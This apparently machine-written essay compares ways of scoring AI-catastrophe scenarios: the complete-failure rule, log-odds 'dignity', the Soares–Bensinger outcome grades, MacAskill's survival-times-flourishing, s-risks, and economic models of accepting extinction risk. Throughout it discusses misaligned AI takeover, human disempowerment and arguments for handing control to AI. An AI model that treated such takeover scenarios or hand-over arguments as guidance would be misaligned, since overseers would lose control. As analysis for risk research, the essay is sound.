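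One objection to the argument from credit is that people can also survive by luck. Suppose the AI's hardware fails an hour before it would have released a lethal pathogen. The company deserves no more credit than if everyone had died, but the complete-failure rule doesn't count this branch as a failure, because everyone is alive. If undeserved luck were enough to give an outcome the lowest score, lucky survival would get that score too. A defender can accept this and say that the argument applies to plans, which most people want a scenario analysis to evaluate. But then the argument gives no separate reason to score the rescued ending lowest.

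Rescues that people prepare for are a harder test of the complete-failure rule. Suppose a company stores brain scans in several places, some beyond Earth, with instructions for whoever finds them. The chance of extinction stays at 10%, but the chance of a rescue after extinction rises from 1% to 3%. In 10,000 imagined runs of history, 1,000 end in extinction, and the number of rescues rises from 10 to 30. The company deserves credit for the extra 20. Yet under the rule its plan scores the same with or without the scans, so the rule gives no reason to store them even if storage is free.

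The obvious fix is to let the chance of a rescue break ties between plans with the same chance of extinction. This handles free storage correctly. If storage costs money, though, spending that money to cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.8% would spare as many runs as the 20 extra rescues (0.2% of all runs), and nobody in them would have to die first. Storage could also make the company's managers feel safer and take less care. If that raised the chance of extinction from 10% to about 10.2%, there would be as many unrescued extinctions as without storage. These are good reasons to put prevention first, but they don't justify giving a deliberate precaution no credit.

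### Planning without lucky events

An analyst tests a company's plan to find out where it fails. Suppose it fails because nobody can switch the AI off. If the analyst then adds a rescue to the scenario and labels the branch a success, someone who reads only the labels won't learn about that flaw.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised a similar habit in his April 2022 post "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at making AI safe. In the post he imagines someone arguing that everyone is dead anyway if their clever scheme can't work, so they might as well assume it will. This sounds like expected-value reasoning, because there is nothing to win in the worlds where the scheme fails.

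Yudkowsky's main answer is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They make another each time they meet an unwelcome fact, and soon they are planning for a world that hardly resembles the real one. If four independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.16%. He adds that plans built this way often do harm and draw resources away from work that fits the likely facts. He expects the people who prepared for the likely situation to be best placed to use any unexpected luck.

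He was writing about ways to prevent the disaster, so applying this to rescues extends his argument. The extension seems fair, because a planner who assumes a rescue doesn't have to prevent anything, which makes a rescue an even more convenient assumption than a clever scheme.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the book's online resources, argues that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. The online resources discuss many strange scenarios, but the page warns that these shouldn't distract from the most likely outcome, in which an AI uses up the Earth for raw materials and wipes out humanity in the process. It compares the book's title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison. That is still the right thing to shout, even though a brilliant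 doctor might find a cure that leaves the friend alive but paralysed from the neck down. This is advice about emphasis, and the page describes the unlikely scenarios as catastrophically bad "in most cases", which is a weaker claim than the complete-failure rule.

One objection is that people use scenario analysis to look at unlikely branches, so the way to avoid wishful thinking would be to estimate each branch's probability honestly. If a rescue has one chance in a thousand, the analyst should write that down and weight the branch accordingly. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, defends a related attitude with an example from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind looks for "outs", the few draws that could still win the game, and plans for one of them without forgetting how unlikely it is. Ladish distinguishes this from assuming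 that the card will come.

A commenter on the post replied that a planner in the real world, unlike a card player, doesn't know all the outs. Someone who stakes everything on the one out they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. Estimates of the chance of rescue have the same weakness, because nobody knows which civilisations might find a store of brain scans. A figure like "one in a thousand" would be a guess, possibly by someone who badly wants reassurance.

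It makes sense to score every plan first as though no rescue will come. The analyst can then report possible rescues on a separate line, with whatever probability seems defensible. This keeps the flaw in the plan visible without implying that the revived people's lives are worth nothing.

### Scoring effort by the log-odds of survival

Planners who expect to fail complain instead that if almost every branch ends in extinction whatever they do, almost every branch gets the same label, and the plans start to look equally pointless. Expected value does separate the plans, because a 2% chance of survival is twice as good as a 1% chance. But people round off tiny chances, as Yudkowsky did when he joked that doubling our chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%".

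His answer was to score effort by how much it raises the log-odds of survival, a quantity he called dignity. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, or *p*/(1 − *p*). The base-2 logarithm of the odds gives a score in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, multiplying them by 2.02 and gaining about 1.01 bits. A project that adds the same one percentage point by raising the chance from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by only 1.04 and gains about 0.06 bits.

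The reason for this measure is that the chance of solving a hard problem may follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve as work accumulates. A large amount of good work hardly raises the chance of success near the bottom of the curve but raises it a lot near the middle. In log-odds the curve becomes a straight line, so equal amounts of progress earn equal scores regardless of the starting point.

With this measure, an analyst can mark two endings as complete failures and still say that people did better in one of them. In Yudkowsky's example, humanity dies with more dignity if researchers warn the managers of an AI project and the managers have reasonable grounds for going ahead than if nobody tries to produce a warning. A commenter on Ladish's post suggested that the measure has a practical advantage, because people who see a 0% chance of survival under every plan may still be able to tell which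 plan is more dignified.

Log-odds can mislead someone who is unsure how bad the situation is. Suppose a planner thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Project X would raise 1% to 2% but achieve nothing in the better case. Project Y would raise 50% to 60% but achieve nothing in the worse case. On average, X adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival and Y adds 5. But X adds an average of 0.51 bits of log-odds and Y only 0.29, so a planner who maximised expected bits would choose the project that adds a tenth as much to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky offered dignity largely as a way to stay motivated and honest when survival looked very unlikely. He wrote that he had worked hardest when it looked closer to 50%, as someone maximising expected value would.

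Ladish thought the strategy was sound but badly named, because "dying with dignity" suggests a patient who has accepted death. He reported that one leading researcher lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky repeat that every plan would fail.

Yudkowsky defined the measure by survival and did not say whether a later rescue would count. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and there is a 10% chance of a rescue if everyone dies. Counting rescue as survival makes the total chance 10.9%, and a project that raises the chance of survival without rescue from 1% to 2% raises that total to 11.8%. The project's score falls from 1.01 bits to 0.13, although it still adds 0.9 percentage points to the total. A planner who scored effort in bits and counted rescue as survival would therefore give the project much less credit for preventing extinction.

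## The case for grading endings by how much of the future's value is left

The complete-failure rule and the log-odds of survival both depend on whether humanity survives. Grading endings by value instead measures how much good a branch contains, as a share of the most that humanity could have attained. A future as good as any within reach scores 100%, an empty universe scores zero, and a future with more bad than good scores below zero.

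Extinction branches can score very differently on this scale. In one, a misaligned AI kills everyone and fills the galaxy with machinery that has no value to anyone. In the branch with the brain scans, the AI also kills everyone, but the revived humans may go on to achieve most of what humanity could have achieved. A human civilisation that survived might also score low, perhaps 3% if it lasted a billion years but wasted nearly all of its opportunities.

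The main argument for grading extends Parfit's. If extinction is so terrible because the future is lost, an analyst should also care about any event that destroys the same future, even if everyone survives it.

### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published seven grades that work this way. The grades apply to all the space humanity could in principle reach before cosmic expansion or the borders of an advanced alien civilisation stopped us.

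| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with computers that run glorious civilisations of merely human minds |
| Pretty good | Worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience |
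| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but short of strong dystopia |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Only the top grade has a percentage. The others compare an ending with a benchmark, so they rank endings without showing how far apart they are. Extinction has no grade of its own, and an extinction branch can in principle get almost any grade, depending on what follows. If an AI kills everyone and covers the region with tiny molecular squiggles (Soares's example of a worthless product), the ending is an unconscious meh. The branch with the brain scans could be a strong utopia if the revived humans had the whole region to themselves, since they might lose only a small part of it through a delay of a million years. But another civilisation found the scans and presumably wants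 some of that space, so a lower grade seems more likely.

The enclaves of 2196, in which 220 million people live comfortably while an AI colonises hundreds of star systems, are harder to grade. If nothing the AI does in those star systems has any value, then nearly the whole region contains nothing of value, and the ending gets about the same grade as the squiggles, even though people are alive and healthy.

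### The odds Soares gave

Bensinger asked Soares how likely each grade was in four cases. In the first, humans solve every problem in aiming a superintelligent AI at what we would ideally want. In the second, humans somehow never build advanced AI or radically amplify their own intelligence. In the third, a random alien species that has solved its own version of the alignment problem turns up tomorrow, takes over the region and pursues its goals. In the fourth, humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

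Soares called his answers very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He gave them as numbers only because words like "likely" would have been even less informative.

The first case is good almost by definition. One reader complained that it amounts to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Another reader saw more room for failure, because many people might each control an aligned AI and follow short-sighted incentives to disaster. That reader roughly halved their odds of a good outcome for this reason.

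For the second case, Soares thought that humans without superintelligence would probably meet someone more powerful. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control of the region. The table shows his odds, with percentages in brackets. "~0" means less than 0.5%. The last column combines his figures, assuming that a misaligned AI built by aliens has the same odds as one built by us.

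| Grade | Aliens with superintelligence | Misaligned AI | Humans without superintelligence, if nobody interferes | Humans without superintelligence, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 (1%) | ~0 | 10 (14%) | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 1 (1%) | ~0 | 50 (68%) | 14% |
| Pretty good | 40 (43%) | ~0 | 2 (3%) | 22% |
| Conscious meh | 20 (22%) | 1 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 15% |
| Unconscious meh | 25 (27%) | 9 (90%) | 5 (7%) | 42% |
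| Weak dystopia | 5 (5%) | ~0 | 1 (1%) | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Total of the odds | 92 | 10 | 73 | |

Humans could easily be extinct in both of the first two columns, since Soares's median guess is that many aliens would kill us if we were the weaker party. Yet he gives the aliens a 46% chance of a pretty good or better ending, and the misaligned AI almost none. He expects evolved minds to have more in common with us than an AI trained by anything like current methods would, even if they never match us exactly.

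Uncertainty about consciousness explains part of the spread within the alien column. Soares thinks that human consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolution, and that a very powerful system could do without it. His example is a time machine that takes random actions and restarts the universe until it is full of paperclips. The machine would produce that outcome as reliably as a highly intelligent agent, without thinking or feeling. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at only 1:2 or 1:3. But he finds it plausible that humanity, on reflection, would much prefer a universe of busy evolved creatures to an empty one, even if the creatures felt nothing.

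Soares suspects, without much confidence, that aliens would do orders of magnitude worse with the future than humans whom nobody interferes with. A planner who relied on the table alone could underestimate this gap, because aliens look about half as good there as those humans, who have an 85% chance of a pretty good ending or better. Soares advises against destroying ourselves and hoping that aliens make something of our part of the universe, even setting aside how far away they may be.

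Soares also isn't lenient about AI, even though he grades endings. He calls the default outcome of building it "catastrophic failure", and expects humanity to turn the region into a valueless wasteland by accident. If a misaligned AI kills everyone and nobody else turns up, his grading and the complete-failure rule give almost the same score.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

*Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value* argues against treating every future as either worthless or wonderful. It describes a story common among rationalists, a community of writers much concerned with AI risk, in which everyone dies if people fail to solve the alignment problem and the result is roughly utopia if they succeed.

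MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, rejects the second half of that story. He multiplies two quantities, "Surviving" and "Flourishing". Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so humanity could reach 100% without achieving everything that physics allows.

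He estimates surviving at above 80% and flourishing at below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk to survival.

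If *S* is the estimate for surviving and *F* is the estimate for flourishing, the ratio between the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*). This ratio is very sensitive to the estimates. It is 361 when *S* is 95% and *F* is 5%, 9,801 when they are 99% and 1%, and 1 when both are 50%.

MacAskill defends the low estimate for flourishing against the objection that a future without war or poverty sounds like more than a tenth of what anyone could want. He argues that people asked to picture utopia tend to describe a society like ours without its most obvious flaws, and that the step from the present to that society may be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. He and Fin Moorhouse compare a near-best future to an uninhabited island that an expedition is trying to find. They think the island is small and that most crews will not steer towards it.

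The ratio of 36 compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks it may well be harder to make progress on flourishing than on survival, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two deserve priority of about the same order. A world that only just escapes destruction is also more likely than average to be badly run, so its future is probably worth less, which somewhat lowers the value of preventing extinction.

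He treats both human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as futures of roughly zero value, and he does not grade extinction branches. But he defines surviving by the value that remains, so the branch with the brain scans could count as surviving, just as it could count as an OK outcome under Maxipok.

An analyst can include all extinction branches in the formula by adding a term, *E*, for the average value of what follows a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then *SF* + (1 − *S*)*E*. If *E* is 2% of the best feasible future, removing all risk to survival adds 0.2 × (10% − 2%), or 1.6 percentage points instead of 2. But if *E* were as high as *F*, preventing the catastrophe would bring no long-term gain. Anyone who grades this way therefore needs a good reason to think that what follows a catastrophe is usually worse than what follows survival.

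### Permanent disempowerment as a failure

In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov argues for distinguishing three outcomes: eutopia (a very good but not perfect future), disempowerment and extinction. People often confuse disempowerment with one of the other two. Some take the word as a euphemism for extinction. Others already feel powerless but fine, so they see little difference between disempowerment and a good future.

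This makes some rebuttals weaker than they seem. Suppose someone argues that AI will kill everyone, and a listener replies that it would probably care about us just enough to keep us alive. The reply may be right about extinction, but Nesov thinks many of Yudkowsky's arguments still hold if an AI cares about us a little, and that they then point to disempowerment or worse. If permanently losing control is about as serious as dying out, the ending the listener predicts is not much better than extinction.

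His own test for a good future is whether biological humans get the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings themselves, with no fixed limit on how much they can matter. Those who prefer to stay as they are should also keep reasonable resources. A future would fail this test if AIs let a few people grow into roles that are impressive but carry no real influence.

How bad disempowerment is on a graded scale depends heavily on how value grows with resources. Suppose an AI leaves humanity the Solar System and takes everything else within reach, roughly 4 billion galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, humanity keeps one star in 4 × 10²⁰. If value grows in proportion to resources and the AI does nothing worthwhile with its share, a happy Solar System scores almost the same as extinction. If a few billion good lives account for most of what matters, it might score 90%. Such a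 future is plausible because the AI would give up almost none of its resources by sparing one planetary system, but nearly all of them by leaving humanity the galaxies.

Other people rank rule by a benevolent AI among the better outcomes. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who expected such rule to be permanent. He didn't prefer it, but he thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo reports that this view is not unusual in San Francisco. She also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who is more positive. If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that handing most high-stakes decisions to AI is very important, provided that the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested,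 and that their values can change as they reflect.

Grading by value gives these writers a strong argument. If people in charge of their own future would achieve only 10% of the possible value, as in MacAskill's illustration, and an aligned AI would achieve 70%, then keeping control gives up most of the possible value. But the same reasoning can justify a dangerous gamble. If a misaligned AI would achieve nothing, handing over control has the same expected value as keeping it when the AI has a one-in-seven chance of being aligned. At slightly better odds, a planner who maximised expected value would hand over control despite a nearly 86% chance of losing everything.

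Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Even if it were, she objects that people would be comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation they no longer direct. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. An analyst who shares her objection can keep the grades and count self-government as part of what makes a future valuable. Benevolent AI rule then scores lower, perhaps much lower, but still above a future in which an AI takes control without caring what people want. That seems better than labelling both futures "disempowerment", which hides what happens to the rest of the future.

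### Survival that is worse than extinction

Weak and strong dystopia are both worse than an empty region, so an ending in which people survive can score below one in which everyone dies. Writers who prioritize reducing suffering have argued for taking such endings more seriously. Risks of suffering on an astronomical scale are usually called "s-risks".

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* objects that people often use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction, which leaves out how good or bad the future would be. To argue for treating s-risks separately, it gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The event is not an existential catastrophe, since almost all of the future's value remains, but it causes vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Extinction would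 prevent both groups from existing. For someone whose first moral priority is to reduce suffering, preventing s-risks should therefore come before preventing extinction.

Suffering on that scale could happen without anyone wanting it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* contrasts factory farming, where animals suffer as a side effect of producing food, with the deliberate cruelty of dictators. It considers the likeliest foreseeable source to be agents who have powerful future technology and are willing to cause massive suffering for their own goals. Solving the technical problem of alignment might not help. *Alignment to Evil* warns that authoritarians could capture the project that solves it and then have an AI that does exactly what they ask.

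Whether a mixed future is worse than nothing depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. If happy and unhappy lives are equally intense, the future with 10³⁵ happy beings is worse than an empty one only if each unhappy life counts more than ten billion times as much as a happy one. MacAskill estimates in draft work that bads like suffering should get 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. At a weight of 4, a future's value falls below zero if more than 20% of its lives are miserable, and at a weight of 10, if more than about 9% are.

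Some suffering-focused views don't use a finite weight. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2023) discusses giving extreme suffering lexical priority, which means that no amount of a lesser concern can outweigh it. On such a view, the 10³⁵ happy lives could not compensate for the 10²⁵ unhappy ones if those were bad enough. An analyst who took this view might rank almost any large future below extinction, since almost all of them will contain some extreme suffering.

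The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering both focus on suffering, but neither endorses bringing about human extinction. Concern about suffering can also be a reason to prefer survival, because humans might one day relieve suffering elsewhere, and if we disappear, someone less compassionate may settle the space we leave. Soares roughly estimates the chance of a dystopia at about 1% if humans without superintelligence keep control of the region and 5% if aliens take it.

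One contributor to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* expects the extreme futures to determine whether survival is good on balance. The contributor thinks it is, because agents who deliberately pursue morally valuable things are more likely than agents who pursue terrible ones. This claim about averages may well be true, but it gives an analyst no reason to score a particular branch of permanent torment above an empty universe just because people are still alive in that branch. If the complete-failure rule means that extinction must have the lowest score for every purpose, it requires that ranking, which is probably its least attractive consequence.

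### Disagreement about what is valuable

One reader started to fill in the seven grades for themselves but soon stopped because they didn't know what "value" meant. A reply told them to use their own conception of what is good, but two analysts who do that can rank the same endings in opposite orders.

The table shows this with three invented endings. In the first, everyone dies and squiggles fill the region. In the second, humans flourish in the Solar System, while an AI holds everything else and does nothing of value with it. In the third, humans fill the whole region, but one life in eight is miserable. The first analyst subtracts miserable lives from happy ones. The second does the same but counts each miserable life ten times. The third cares mainly that a flourishing civilisation exists somewhere.

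| Ending | Subtracts miserable lives | Counts misery ten times | Wants a flourishing civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flourishing Solar System | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 90 |
| Full region, one life in eight miserable | 75 | −37.5 | 60 |

Putting the scores on one scale requires the philosophical assumption that a finite number can represent every harm. Another contributor to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* sees no compelling reason to accept this, even for a utilitarian. Without such numbers, an analyst can't calculate an expected value but may still be able to rank some endings.

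Those who grade endings reply that giving every extinction the same score is also a controversial value judgment, so the complete-failure rule doesn't avoid the problem. They also argue that grading doesn't require objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that people who doubt such facts exist can read "the correct moral view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a similar idea, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. But nobody knows today what that reflection would conclude, so the analyst has a definition of the score but can't calculate it.

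MacAskill wants society to reach "viatopia", a state from which it can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He prefers this to committing to a picture of the ideal future. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* provisionally lists features of viatopia, including keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and organising debate so that better arguments win over time. Analysts with different values could agree on much of that list, so it is useful for comparing plans. It is less useful for scoring a branch that runs for a million years, because by then someone will already have chosen among the possible futures.

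The practical remedy is to publish scores under several theories of value. In the table, all three analysts give the squiggles zero, and none ranks that ending above the flourishing Solar System. This agreement is much safer to act on than the position of the third ending, which scores highest for the first analyst and lowest for the second.

### When the future outweighs everyone alive

Grading by share of value can also give almost no weight to the deaths of everyone alive. If the future could hold 10³⁶ lives, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for the Milky Way, the present population of 8 billion is less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

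Grading by value alone can give strange results, as two earlier examples show. The massacre in the brain-scan branch scores 99.9 because it loses only 0.1% of the future's value. Forethought's authoritarian world government scores 95, although nobody dies in a catastrophe there. Most people would surely call the massacre the worse ending, or at least want a reason for scoring it higher.

The futurist David Wood makes a related complaint in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*. He grants that only a catastrophe without survivors destroys humanity's future, but denies that this justifies ignoring the needs of people alive now to make larger future populations more likely. He also doubts that many people who build new technology use such reasoning in their daily decisions.

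MacAskill replies that the value of outcomes is only one part of morality. He doesn't claim that people should always maximise the good by whatever means, and he accepts special obligations to those alive today, which generally favour work on survival. He adds that he isn't arguing for abandoning common sense when an abstract argument leads to a harmful recommendation. This fairly answers the charge that grading permits atrocities, since a planner can still refuse to kill anyone for a better score, but it doesn't change how the two endings rank.

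The analyst can shorten the horizon. MacAskill also allows this, since "long-term" need not mean trillions of years. Over a single century, the branch with the brain scans scores close to zero. But the score then leaves out the revival, which is most of the reason for grading extinction branches differently.

An analyst could also subtract a penalty for the killing itself. To rank the massacre below the authoritarian government, the penalty has to exceed 4.9% of the future's value. In a future of 10³⁶ lives, each of the 8 billion victims would then have to count as much as about 6 × 10²⁴ people who might live later. An analyst who finds that weight absurd, but still thinks the massacre is the worse ending, can't get that ranking by adding present and future lives in one sum.

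## The case for counting only the harm to people who are alive

An analyst who doesn't want to weigh 8 billion deaths against 10³⁶ future lives can leave the future lives out. The score then depends on how much existing people suffer and how many years of life they lose. If the 8 billion victims in the branch with the brain scans had about 40 years left each, they lose 320 billion years of life in total. That loss is the same whether the galaxy stays empty afterwards or fills with happy people, and it makes the massacre score much worse than Forethought's authoritarian world government, under which nobody dies in a catastrophe.

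### Equivalence, further loss and pro-extinctionism

Torres calls this an equivalence view because it equates the badness of extinction with that of Going Extinct. Being Extinct harms nobody, since everyone is already dead, so the absence of later generations adds nothing to the badness. Torres holds this view with some qualifications and contrasts it with further-loss views, on which Being Extinct is an additional loss, and pro-extinctionist views, on which Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist.

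Torres graphs badness against the number of deaths, with one line for each of three views. The lines rise together until the last death, since most pro-extinctionists also think that killing people is bad. Then the equivalence line goes flat, the further-loss line jumps up and the pro-extinctionist line falls. The size of the jump depends on what one thinks is lost. Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars implies an enormous jump, while someone who mainly regrets unfinished science or decaying works of art might draw a much smaller one.

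The best-known pro-extinctionist is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, people who exist have both pleasures and pains, but if they had never existed, the absence of pain would be good and the absence of pleasure wouldn't be bad, because nobody would be missing it. Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and accepts only the second. Other pro-extinctionists want humans to go extinct so that the rest of nature is spared. Very few endorse mass murder, although a group called the Gaia Liberation Front has proposed it.

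The views disagree most sharply about voluntary extinction. Torres imagines an AI causing it by persuading people, with good arguments and no coercion, to stop having children. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, an early further-loss theorist, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

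Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result through T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist can't reject anything. So if a principle allowed extinction without any involuntary harm to the people alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong. But people could reasonably reject a principle that let a company build an AI likely to kill everyone, because the people it would kill are alive and have an excellent reason to object.

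### Knowing that the end has come

An equivalence theorist can still think that extinction would be worse than its death toll alone would make it. Torres's "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis" is that people who know they are the last will suffer in ways that the victims of other disasters do not. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many people who knew extinction was near would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. For example, someone developing a medical treatment that will take 50 years has little reason to continue if no one will be alive to receive it.

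This applies to voluntary extinction too, since the last few people would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. Benatar generally thinks it is wrong to have children, but he thinks these last lives might be so miserable that it could be justified to create some extra people and phase humanity out more gently.

If an AI killed everyone instantly and without warning, no one would suffer, so an equivalence theorist would have to say whether death itself harms the person who dies. Epicureans say it doesn't, because the dead no longer exist to be harmed. An equivalence theorist who agreed would have to score the instant death of 8 billion people as no loss. Most people would surely take that as a reason to reject the Epicurean view.

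### How the endings score

When 8 billion people are alive, extinction is the worst violent catastrophe, but only because it has the most victims. Extinction doesn't automatically get the lowest score. If a disease killed the 220 million people left in the enclaves of 2196, humanity would be extinct, but by this count the disaster would be smaller than one that killed a billion people today and left 7 billion alive. Life in the enclaves might score fairly well, since the people there are healthy and comfortable, and their main complaint would be that they can't leave.

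A later rescue improves the score only by restoring people who died. If rescuers revive a billion of the 8 billion victims from scans and each lives another 40 years, the analyst could take 40 billion years off the loss of 320 billion, assuming that a restored copy is the same person. If aliens instead grow new humans from DNA, the score doesn't change, however many there are and however happily they live, because nobody who died is restored. The complete-failure rule gives no credit for either rescue.

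### How much extinction risk is extra wealth worth?

Economists have worked out how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, describes a simple model, and a journal published the paper's final version in 2024. People choose how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year. The utility of a year of life at consumption *c* is

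- *u*(*c*) = *ū* + log *c*, if *γ* = 1
- *u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), if *γ* > 1

Here *γ* is risk aversion: the higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* is there to make life worth more than that. Setting today's average American consumption at 1, expected utility is proportional to e^(−*δT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*)). It reaches its maximum when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, has risen to *g*/*δ*:

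*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*δ*

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction a year (he says he made up the risk figure). Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and people should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 times annual consumption. With *γ* = 1 that value is 6 + log *c*, so log *c* has to rise by 4, or about a 55-fold increase in consumption. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

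| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people shouldn't run the AI at all, even with *γ* = 1.

The accepted risk drops so quickly because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. At *γ* = 2, *u*(*c*) is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A single gamble for infinite wealth would therefore be worth at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Longer lives don't run into this ceiling. As Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years at today's standard of living, and people valued all those years equally, the gamble would be worth up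 to a 50% risk at any value of *γ*.

Jones adds up utility over an endless future, not just over the lives of people alive today. But in this simple model, the number of people and the length of the future multiply the gains and the losses equally, so they cancel out. An analyst who counted only the remaining years of people now alive would get the same table.

### A scenario tree with a price on extinction

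Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine this kind of calculation with a scenario tree. It has four forks, each with its own probability:

- *p*₁: an AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*₂: it takes over the important decisions.
- *p*₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄: its goals begin well, but it can't correct them when circumstances change.

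Two branches end in doom, which here covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, so its probability is *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. If every fork is 50:50, this comes to 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The other branches end in slow growth without such an AI, faster growth with people still in charge, or "cornucopia", in which a well-meaning AI runs a fully automated economy.

In the welfare calculation, doom means extinction and has a utility of zero. A planner chooses between 1.75% growth with no risk and an AI takeover that brings 30% growth if it doesn't kill everyone at once. In the baseline, with a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts the takeover only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts only if it is at least 196 years away. The acceptable immediate risk is 45%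 with a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

That last figure is far below the one-in-seven limit in Jones's model with the same risk aversion. Much of the gap comes from a choice about units. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. In the baseline, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the baseline threshold would be about 16% instead of 0.28%, so the 0.28% figure is not a good measure of the risk people would accept.

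Their argument for spending more on safety depends less on this choice. Even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction from an otherwise ideal AI takeover. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%.

Growiec and Prettner also count later generations. But at a discount rate of 3%, about 78% of the total weight falls in the first 50 years, so the planner cares mostly about years when many people alive today will still be living.

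### If everyone alive will die anyway

In both models, the main tradeoff is between wealth and extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead weighs extinction against years of life. He starts from the premise that without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, everyone alive today will die within a few decades. He therefore thinks developing it is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, in which a player who doesn't pull the trigger is safe.

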